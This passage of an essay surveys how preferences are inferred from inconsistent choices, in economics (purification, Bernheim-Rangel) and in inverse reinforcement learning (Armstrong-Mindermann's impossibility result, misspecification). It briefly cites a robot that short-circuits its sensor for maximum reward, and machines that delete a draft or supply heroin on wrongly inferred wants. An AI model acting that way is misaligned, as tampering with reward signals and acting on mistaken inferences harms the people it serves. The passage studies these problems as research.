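|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
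| Los Angeles, San Francisco, New York | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

In each of the three pairs, she sometimes chose one option and sometimes the other, so Bernheim and Rangel's method would not rank the options in any pair unless an evaluator had grounds for discarding some of her choices. Apesteguia and Ballester's method gives her a complete ranking by reversing the preference she showed least reliably.

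That is sensible if she has a settled ranking and sometimes slips. As long as she follows it more often than not on every pair, her majority choices will match it once she has made enough of them, but ten choices per pair may not be enough. Suppose she prefers New York to Los Angeles but has a 40% chance of slipping each time she chooses between them. She would then have about a one in six chance of choosing Los Angeles at least 6 times out of 10, so the cycle could easily be an accident. If her chance of slipping were only 20%, the probability would be well under one in a hundred, and it would be much harder to believe in a hidden ranking that puts New York first.

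The winning margin is also thin. If she had chosen Los Angeles over New York one more time, and San Francisco over Los Angeles one time fewer, the ranking Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco would have won, contradicting 11 choices instead of 13. The result also depends on how often she faces each pair. Suppose she faced Los Angeles and New York thirty times instead of ten, and still chose Los Angeles 60% of the time. The ranking New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles would now contradict 23 choices, and Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco only 21. A travel agent could therefore change the result by repeatedly asking about one pair, even if her wants stayed the same. The economist could correct for this by giving each pair equal weight, if he thought each pair was equally good evidence.

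When Francene favors one option in each pair 7 times in 10, three rankings tie at 13 contradictions each, so counting contradictions doesn't identify a single best ranking. These are the same three rankings she could reach by reversing one preference. More choices might reveal a settled ranking, or she might have no overall ranking.

### Three inconsistencies without a culprit

Both methods are easier to defend if one can tell which choices were mistakes, and sometimes one can. For example, energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers pick one that costs them more than another would have. Hardly anyone would object to calling that an error, because the tariffs differ only in price and customers would rather pay less. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, contrast this with three well-known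 cases in which the options have no such objective ranking.

In a study published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money, at each of a range of sums. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it back at each of the same prices. Both groups could leave with a mug or with money on identical terms, but the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

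Different students answered the two questions, so nobody in the study contradicted herself. But the researchers assigned the students at random, so the sellers would presumably have put a lower value on the mug if they had been choosers. The usual explanation is that giving something up feels worse than failing to gain it. Being handed a mug a minute ago is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so something seems to have gone wrong. The sellers may have valued the mug too highly, the choosers may have valued it too little, or neither figure may reflect anything the students wanted before someone asked.

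In the second case, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, and the researchers varied the delivery time separately. Whatever the delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon. Someone's hunger today doesn't indicate how hungry she will be next week. But a worker who has just eaten may underestimate how much she will enjoy a Mars bar, just as a hungry one may overestimate it. The experiment doesn't show which of them judges next week's snack more accurately.

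The third case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, in a version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. It involves two choices between gambles, which are easy to describe using a hundred-ticket lottery.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
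| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are similar and the prize is much larger. An agent who maximises expected utility can't have both preferences. If U is her utility function, she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.01 × U(nothing). She prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 under exactly the same condition. This is because, as the table shows, the gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is the same as Gamble 2.

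Savage first gave the common answers. Since they conflicted with his own theory, he drew up the lottery tickets and asked himself a simpler question, whether he would give up an outright $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, and concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all and had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues point out that Savage had added a third choice to the original two, then trusted his reaction to it more than his reactions to the others. He was entitled to do that, but someone else might trust a different reaction and give up the preference for Gamble 1. Others might keep both of the common answers, since some theories of rational choice permit them. Savage's reflection gave him preferences he could accept, but it is less clear that he had held them all along.

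### An inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists nevertheless believe that consistent preferences lie beneath inconsistent choices. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein advocate nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option. They argue that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists who accept this try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen under those conditions, a procedure Hausman calls preference purification.

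Infante and colleagues object that behavioural welfare economics treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has consistent preferences, but hunger, inattention and other ordinary psychological factors distort them before they show up in choices. Economists don't claim that people are literally built like this, but they do assume that everyone could form consistent preferences by reasoning without error. Infante and colleagues complain that economists neither describe that reasoning nor offer evidence that people are capable of it.

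The paper tests the assumption with an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. It then introduces SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations favour fruit overall, he will take the fruit wherever it is. But they may not settle how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. In that case he has a preference gap, and like Joe he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Following that inclination breaks no principle of reasoning, so a perfect reasoner could choose just as Joe does.

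A defender of purification might reply that a truly rational person must have complete preferences, so SuperReasoner would have to close his gap, if necessary by picking a ranking arbitrarily. But that wouldn't show what Joe wants, because a preference SuperReasoner invented was never Joe's. Money-pump arguments don't help much either because, as Infante and colleagues note, an agent who refuses every exchange is safe from money pumps, even though what it ends up with depends entirely on what it started with.

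The thought experiment stipulates that Joe's reasons don't settle how his options compare, but many people in cafeterias may have reasons that do. It still shows that someone can choose differently under different frames without making a mistake. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't prove error, and whether Joe has made a mistake depends on facts about him.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker offer the most explicit method of purification. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The patient's answers don't fit expected utility theory, so the doctor fits them to cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people respond to a distorted weight w(p) instead of the probability p and give losses more weight than equal gains. She then replaces the distorted weights with the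 true probabilities, removes the extra weight on losses, and uses the resulting utilities to choose for the patient.

The model can explain the common answers in the Allais case if w(1) − w(0.99) is sufficiently greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10), so that moving from a 99% chance to certainty feels like a bigger step than moving from 10% to 11%. Replacing each weight with the true probability makes both steps equal to 0.01. The method then recommends either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4, depending on how much more the person values the larger prize.

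The answer is definite, but it depends on treating the distorted weights as a mistake. Infante and colleagues ask what the mistake could be. The person behaves as though she had false beliefs about the odds, but her beliefs are correct, since the experimenter has told her every probability and she could repeat them accurately.

They do allow the doctor to use the method for a more modest purpose. An economist modeling where the unemployed live may have to assign a single address to someone who has two homes, but nobody concludes from this that the person lives in only one of them. In the same way, the doctor can adjust the patient's answers to fit her model without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. Bleichrodt and his co-authors come close to accepting this when they admit that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

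### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman (2016) replies to the charge in *On the Econ within*. He divides it into three objections, which are that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He denies that purification needs an inner agent. Suppose that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These are ordinary facts about an actual person, and Hausman thinks they show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would therefore prefer fruit if he made no mistake.

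The rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), gives the example different details. This Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much of a slave to past resolutions. At the counter, with the cake in front of him, he weighs all this and chooses cake. Later, in front of a mirror and no longer hungry, he weighs the same things differently and regrets his choice. Yet if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman needs a reason to trust the Joe at the mirror over the Joe at the counter. One could ask Joe which of them is closer to his true self, but his answer may depend on whether he is at the counter or the mirror when he gives it.

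Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the alternatives without bias. Infante and colleagues respond by citing preference reversal. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options or to put a money value on each. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some pairs of options they produce systematically different rankings, apparently because choosing and pricing involve different mental operations. The experimenter would need to know which operation reveals the person's true preference.

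Hausman is right that regret is evidence of preference. If Joe regretted choosing the cake in every setting, even while eating it at the counter, it would be unreasonable to insist that he had no preference for fruit. The claim that he has no such preference is strongest when his regret depends on the frame, as his choices do. Many real cases probably lie between these two, and settling them would take a longer record of a person's reactions than either side describes.

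### Closest consistent preferences

A defender of purification can also do without a special process of reasoning or a rational self hidden inside the actual person. This defence relies on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came by them. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes fitted together and were otherwise as close as possible to her current ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must choose fruit to do so, and believes that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to take the cake, his attitudes clash. Replacing that intention with an intention to take the fruit removes the clash, so his purified preference is for fruit.

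This removes the objection about psychology, but Joe could resolve the clash just as well by giving up his intention to stay healthy and eating the cake. Each repair changes one attitude, so neither is obviously closer to the Joe who exists. Francene's cycle raises the same problem. A defender can choose between the repairs using outside evidence, for instance that good health usually makes people's lives go better. That may be a good way to decide what to serve Joe for lunch, but it is much weaker evidence of what he wants, because it would equally favour fruit for a man who had never cared about his health.

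The method sometimes does better. If Joe's intention to stay healthy also supports his running, his early nights and his plan to give up smoking, dropping it would disrupt all three, while changing his lunch would disrupt almost nothing. Choosing fruit then stays closer to his current preferences, for reasons that are his own. How to measure closeness in general is an open question, including whether one deeply held value should count for more than several passing desires.

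### Desires that leave the ranking open

Thoma agrees with much of the case against purification and presents it as a dilemma. If a person's consistent preferences are actual states of her mind, then every inconsistent choice goes against her own better judgment, which is hard to believe of someone who gives the common answers to Allais. If her consistent preferences are only those she would have in better conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Thoma's example is a person who would no longer want to read or learn if she already had all publicly available information, which doesn't mean she has no interest in learning today.

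Thoma suggests starting from what people want out of their options, such as health, taste or a low price. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose. The desires are often vague, so there may be several acceptable ways to combine them, and the way the options are framed can lead someone to one or another without her making a mistake. On this view, Joe really wants health and pleasure, and these desires don't determine a ranking of cake and fruit.

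Thoma uses this to defend Bernheim and Rangel. Infante and colleagues had treated Bernheim and Rangel's method as close to purification because it ranks options only when choices between them agree across frames. The method seems to require an explanation of why steady choices should express what a person wants when variable ones don't. Thoma answers that both kinds do. When someone chooses the same option under every frame, that option appears to serve her desires better on any acceptable way of combining them. When her choice varies, her desires don't settle which option is better. This matches the traveller with several utility functions, who prefers one trip to another only if every function ranks it higher.

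However, the method is limited by the range of frames in the record. With the scores for company and quiet used earlier, New York beats San Francisco whenever company has a weight above 0.5. Suppose the traveller's desires allow any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, but she always books her holidays just after a phone call with her brother, when company has a weight of at least 0.55. She will choose New York every time. Bernheim and Rangel's method would then rank New York above San Francisco, although her desires leave the matter open. An observer would have to see what she books after a crowded week at work to discover this.

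Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, would stop trying to rank options on a person's behalf and instead judge policies by whether they give her more to choose from. Thoma replies that the critique of purification does not justify going that far, because the person's choices still settle many comparisons between options.

### Stating the values behind an inference

The debate has since moved towards what an economist must assume before inferring anything from inconsistent choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should state the values they rely on. One common value is consumer sovereignty, the principle that whatever a person chooses in a situation is better for her in that situation. Another is the principle that what is better for her does not depend on the frame. An economist can hold both while a person's choices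 are consistent. But if Joe takes cake under one display and fruit under the other, holding both implies that cake is both better and worse for him than fruit.

An economist can avoid the conflict by declining to rank cake and fruit, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or by giving up one of the principles. If he gives up consumer sovereignty, he needs a way to tell which choices are errors. He could instead start from his own definition of what is good for people, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev warn that this may violate normative individualism, which requires him to judge a person's life by that person's own standards. They consider normative individualism the value most worth keeping, and they propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for people's errors.

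These principles concern what is good for Joe, which Hausman insists can differ from what Joe prefers, since people sometimes knowingly choose against their own interests. But anyone who wants to infer Joe's preferences faces a similar decision, because his lunches are consistent with two readings. An observer who says he really prefers fruit has to treat the cake as a slip, and one who says he has no preference has to treat both choices as acceptable.

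## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Watching Joe for longer would not, by itself, show which reading of his lunches is right. In machine learning, programs that use inverse reinforcement learning infer goals that would explain a person's actions, often so that a machine can pursue those goals for her. The method resembles revealed preference theory but covers long sequences of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Most such programs assume that the person pursues her goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and proved that her behaviour then places no limit on what she might want.

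### Policies, planners and rewards

The model has three parts. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases, ignorance and bad habits. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and those wants would do exactly what the observed agent does.

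Suppose Joe's cafeteria puts either the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter, and he always takes whichever is in front. With two situations and two actions, he could have had any of four policies. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so a shortage of data can't explain any difficulty that follows.

In one planner and reward function pair compatible with Joe's behaviour, he wants fruit but grabs carelessly. The reward function gives 1 to fruit and 0 to cake in both situations, and the planner takes whatever is in front of him. Swapping the two rewards gives another compatible pair, in which he wants cake but grabs just as carelessly.

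Any reward function can fit any behaviour. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always produces π. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour. Observing π rules out only planners that would not produce it for any reward function.

The rest of the argument uses three of the compatible pairs, which the paper calls degenerate. The table lists the rewards for each action.

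| Planner | Cake in front: take cake | Cake in front: take fruit | Fruit in front: take cake | Fruit in front: take fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and takes what is in front | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

On the first account, Joe wants nothing and acts from habit. On the second, he wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. On the third, every lunch he has taken was the worse one by his own standards. An observer can construct the same three accounts of any agent. Because the first account always fits, even someone who knew everything Joe would ever do couldn't tell from this whether he has a hidden preference or none.

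Other ambiguities in inferring goals are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's ranking of policies unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version an observer picks. Some ambiguities also shrink when the observer watches the agent in more varied surroundings. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two environments and shows that the best behaviour in the first rules out more reward functions than the best behaviour in the second. A reward function learned only in the second may therefore fail in the first. But new surroundings can't remove the ambiguity about Joe's planner, because any policy, however many situations it covers, could come from a planner that ignores rewards.

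### What the ignorance could cost

Suppose a machine orders Joe's lunch for ten days, choosing either fruit or cake each day. Joe gets a reward of 1 for each lunch he wants and 0 for each of the others. If the machine orders fruit on f days, it falls short of the best possible total by 10 − f if he wants fruit, and by f if he wants cake. These shortfalls add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The largest possible shortfall is 10, so whatever the machine orders, Joe might have wants for which its shortfall is at least half the maximum.

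This is a small case of a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) about machines whose reward readings may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Without some assumption about which readings are faulty, the robot can't tell whether to trust that reading and stay in the shower or go and bake cakes.

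The proof pairs each reward function R, with values from 0 to 1, with its reverse, 1 − R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals available under R over t steps, and let G be the total the machine earns. Its regret under R is the shortfall M − G. Under the reverse, the best available total is t − m and the machine earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. Choosing R to make M − m as large as possible gives the bound.

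*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) applies this to people by treating behaviour as a faulty reading of what someone wants. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this step took little work and that the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

The bound concerns the worst case. A designer who is 90% sure that Joe wants fruit can order it every day and expect to fall short by only one lunch in ten. But she can't get that 90% from Joe's behaviour alone.

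### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also have endless theories that fit the same observations, and they prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores every reward looks like the kind of contrived explanation the rule should exclude.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Take any compatible pair, including a sensible one. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

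K(policy) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + a small constant.

A degenerate pair needs only the policy and another short instruction. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is to ignore the rewards and follow the policy. For the greedy planner, it is to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then take the highest. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a small constant.

Together, these show that the degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation. They are simple because they copy the behaviour and add almost nothing to it.

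Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to separate a reward function from its negative. If a planner p turns the reward function R into the behaviour π, then a planner −p, which reverses the sign of every reward before planning, produces π from −R. The traveller who visits her brother every year because she loves him can also be described as someone who can't stand him and reliably chooses what she least wants. Changing signs turns either description into the other, so neither can be much longer than the other.

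These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Simplicity would then select the sensible pair, but only because the designer built in the answer. The proofs therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as taking a maximum or reversing a sign add at most a constant c to the length of a program. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem, and the paper relies on intuition for how low c must be. The same reviewer had complained that an earlier draft gave no upper limit for its constant. A large constant would make the result much weaker.

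Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on informal evidence, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers sway her for each kind of good, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake where people disagree, as they do over Allais's gambles. The policy contains neither kind of detail, so both would make the description longer.

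Disagreement alone is weak support for the conjecture, since choosing between two views of the Allais case takes only one extra bit. The conjecture needs many such choices, which is plausible, but they are hard to count. If it holds, the sensible pair starts at a large disadvantage, because a common way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. A sensible pair 20 bits longer than a degenerate one would start out about a million times less likely. If the conjecture fails, the sensible pair is still only one of the simplest explanations, alongside the degenerate pairs and the version with every want reversed.

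Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to consult the whole policy again for each action it considers, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that ignores rewards in some situations and is greedy in the rest.

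### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a mistake or a reasonable goal. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be solely from what is.

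Suppose the cafeteria sometimes sets the cake and the fruit side by side, and Joe then takes the fruit. All three degenerate pairs fit this choice. But an observer who assumes that people choose well when neither option is more prominent can now conclude that Joe wants fruit and makes a mistake when the cake is in front. Another observer with the same data might assume that Joe wants whatever he takes, and conclude that the position of the food changes his wants and that he never makes a mistake.

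What counts as manipulation also depends on which assumption is chosen. A company shows someone an advertisement, she buys the product, and the company concludes that she likes it. On one account, she is rational and the advertisement changed what she wants. On another, her wants stayed the same and the advertisement made her plan badly. Both accounts predict the purchase, but only the second implies that the company led her to act against her own wants.

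### Writing the mistakes into the model

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If New York is worth 1 more than San Francisco to the traveller, she chooses it about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. Her mistakes are random, and large ones are rarer than small ones.

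Many human errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, thirty days later, takes $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + k × the delay, can explain the reversal. If k is 0.2 per day, the $100 is initially worth about $14.29 to this person and the $110 about $15.28, but thirty days later the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 only about $91.67. An agent who discounts at a constant rate would make the same choice both times.

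In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman included specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in a model of how people plan, and used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's biases and preferences together. Suppose that every week someone sets out for a distant restaurant she loves, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An observer who expects only random slips will conclude that she likes doughnuts best, while one who allows for hyperbolic discounting can conclude that she wanted the restaurant and gave in to temptation.

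A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with possible rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

Inferring what someone wants from her behaviour depends on choosing the right bias to explain her mistakes. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that acted on this inference could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

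### Learning the mistakes from data

Perhaps a program could learn a person's biases instead of relying on a guess about them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents moving around a grid of rewards and hazards. Some agents were overconfident, some saw only nearby rewards, and some gave in to temptation. The program used a neural network to model how an agent plans, then searched for rewards that would lead the network to produce the observed behaviour.

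Because the impossibility result rules out starting with no assumptions, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, so a single planner has to explain many tasks. This assumption still doesn't separate a reward function R from its opposite, −R. The paper therefore tries two further assumptions separately. One is that the agent plans reasonably well, and the other is that the program already knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks.

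Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact method. The resulting loss outweighed the gain from learning, even when the program was given some of the rewards. Better networks could reduce that loss. They would still need an assumption to choose between R and −R, and what they learned from the tasks with known rewards would depend on someone having identified those rewards correctly.

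### Looking inside the agent

Two different mechanisms can produce the same policy, because a policy records only what an agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, which he is unlikely to have. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call his bet or fold, and she calls.

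Alice might call because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, someone could tell which she had by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half.

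Inner evidence of this kind can separate accounts that her call alone cannot, but only if the reader of the code is right about what its parts represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might track something else, and a human brain has no labels. Clippy's engineers know what the utility function slot is for because they built it. For a person, someone has to decide which inner states count as wants and which count as errors in pursuing them, and that decision also requires a normative assumption.

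In practice, one could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. That would settle the matter for most people, because they already assume she knows how to get what she wants when she has all the information.

### How far a slightly wrong assumption can mislead

A small error in an assumption about the planner can lead to a large error in the inferred wants, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, so an approximately correct assumption may not be enough. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if the two rank all policies alike, to 1, if they are opposites.

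Suppose the traveller values a reward a year from now at 0.95 times the same reward today, and her reward function includes a bonus of 9,500 for arriving in New York and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving a year later. The two cancel, since 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500, so they don't affect what she does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that, even when the planner is known, behaviour identifies a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind.

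An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.96 will calculate that a bonus of 9,600 cancels a later penalty of 10,000, so he may attribute both to her without contradicting anything she does. If a designer then uses them with the correct factor of 0.95, a year in New York seems to be worth 100 more than it is, enough to outweigh a real preference for San Francisco worth 10. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

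The same goes for an observer's errors about what the agent's actions lead to. Suppose there is a 10% chance of rain, and the agent's reward function gives an action 9,000 if it rains and −1,000 if it doesn't. The action is worth nothing on average, but to an observer who puts the chance of rain at 11%, it seems to be worth 100. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, which fits Hausman's point about beliefs.

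Their third result is about small errors in the observed behaviour. Under a noisily rational model, choosing New York 50.1% of the time means that the traveller prefers it, and choosing it 49.9% of the time means that she prefers San Francisco. The scale used to compare these two answers ignores how strong a preference is, so it puts them as far apart as possible. But a traveller who barely prefers New York loses little by going to San Francisco, so the error is less serious than it sounds.

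Some errors are harmless. An observer who uses the wrong β will misjudge how strongly she wants things but still rank her policies correctly. The damaging cases above also require reward functions with large parts that cancel out, which few people would recognise as a description of their wants. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true one isn't excluded as well, but this would mean assuming which goals are reasonable. Skalse and Abate's longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, and more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model can therefore help, though nobody can promise in advance how much.

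### What later work has to assume

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, yet both find that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The assumption can still be very useful. In the paper's largest example, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh things such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The assumption is fairly safe there because most drivers want to arrive and know roughly how, but it is much less safe for Joe at the counter.

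*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. An observer who assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can learn which genre is best for her, but not how much she likes the others. She might settle on thrillers and give no further sign of whether she prefers comedies to documentaries.

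He can learn more if he assumes that she is noisily rational and that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate. Suppose her choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and that β is 1. Then she values thrillers ln 2 (about 0.69) more than comedies, and comedies ln 3 (about 1.10) more than documentaries. He can infer these differences from her less favoured choices only because he has assumed how often she makes them.

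*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer reward functions from several imperfect people pursuing the same goal, without assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. The method uses a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. Each limit excludes some reward functions, and together they can leave only those that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody observed comes close to it. But someone has to supply the limits, and one that is too strict may exclude the true reward function. A reward function that gives every action the same number also satisfies every limit, since nobody can fall short when everything is equally good. Kim and colleagues need further conditions to deal with it.

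### Goals that predict the same behaviour

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem with a joke theory of physics, in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories. This doesn't matter for predictions, because a physicist could get every answer right using the angel theory.

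The same holds for two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour. If A and B each combine a goal with a planner, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A over B after watching = odds before × (probability of the behaviour under A ÷ probability under B).

The last factor is always 1, so the odds never change. Behaviour can still change the odds between goals if the observer already assumes something about the planner, such as that Joe chooses well when the cake and the fruit are side by side.

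Unlike the two physical theories, the two accounts can lead to very different results when a machine acts on them. A comment on the post describes a man who drinks a lot of coffee. Perhaps he would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine would reduce his supply. The same reasoning could go badly wrong with heroin. He has never tried it, but if he did, he would probably act as though he wanted more. A machine could conclude that he wants heroin and that avoiding it is his mistake. Almost everyone would reject this conclusion, even though it is consistent with his behaviour.

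If Joe studies only his own behaviour, he is in the same position as the designer. Suppose he has a complete record of his lunches and can predict what he would choose however the cafeteria arranged the food. He could still conclude that he wants fruit but is careless, that he wants whatever is in front of him, or that he has no preference between fruit and cake. Adding the times he has said "I shouldn't have had the cake" doesn't settle it, because saying so is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores every reward could produce those words as easily as the lunches. To get further, he would need either an assumption about which of his actions to trust or evidence from outside the record, such as how he felt while eating the cake.

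## How an agent could learn its values from the inside

Joe knows things about his lunches that nobody watching the counter can see, such as how the cake tasted to him, what he pictured on the way to the cafeteria, and what comes to mind when he asks himself what he wants. Suppose his wants conflict. He enjoys cake, but he also cares about his health, and on most days he thinks he shouldn't have the cake. Philosophers disagree about how someone in his position could find out what he wants, and some of their methods would give him no answer.

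### Looking inward

The simplest account is that Joe learns his values by looking inside himself. John Locke thought that people perceive the workings of their own minds through an "internal Sense", and some modern philosophers suppose that the mind has a kind of scanner that detects its own states.

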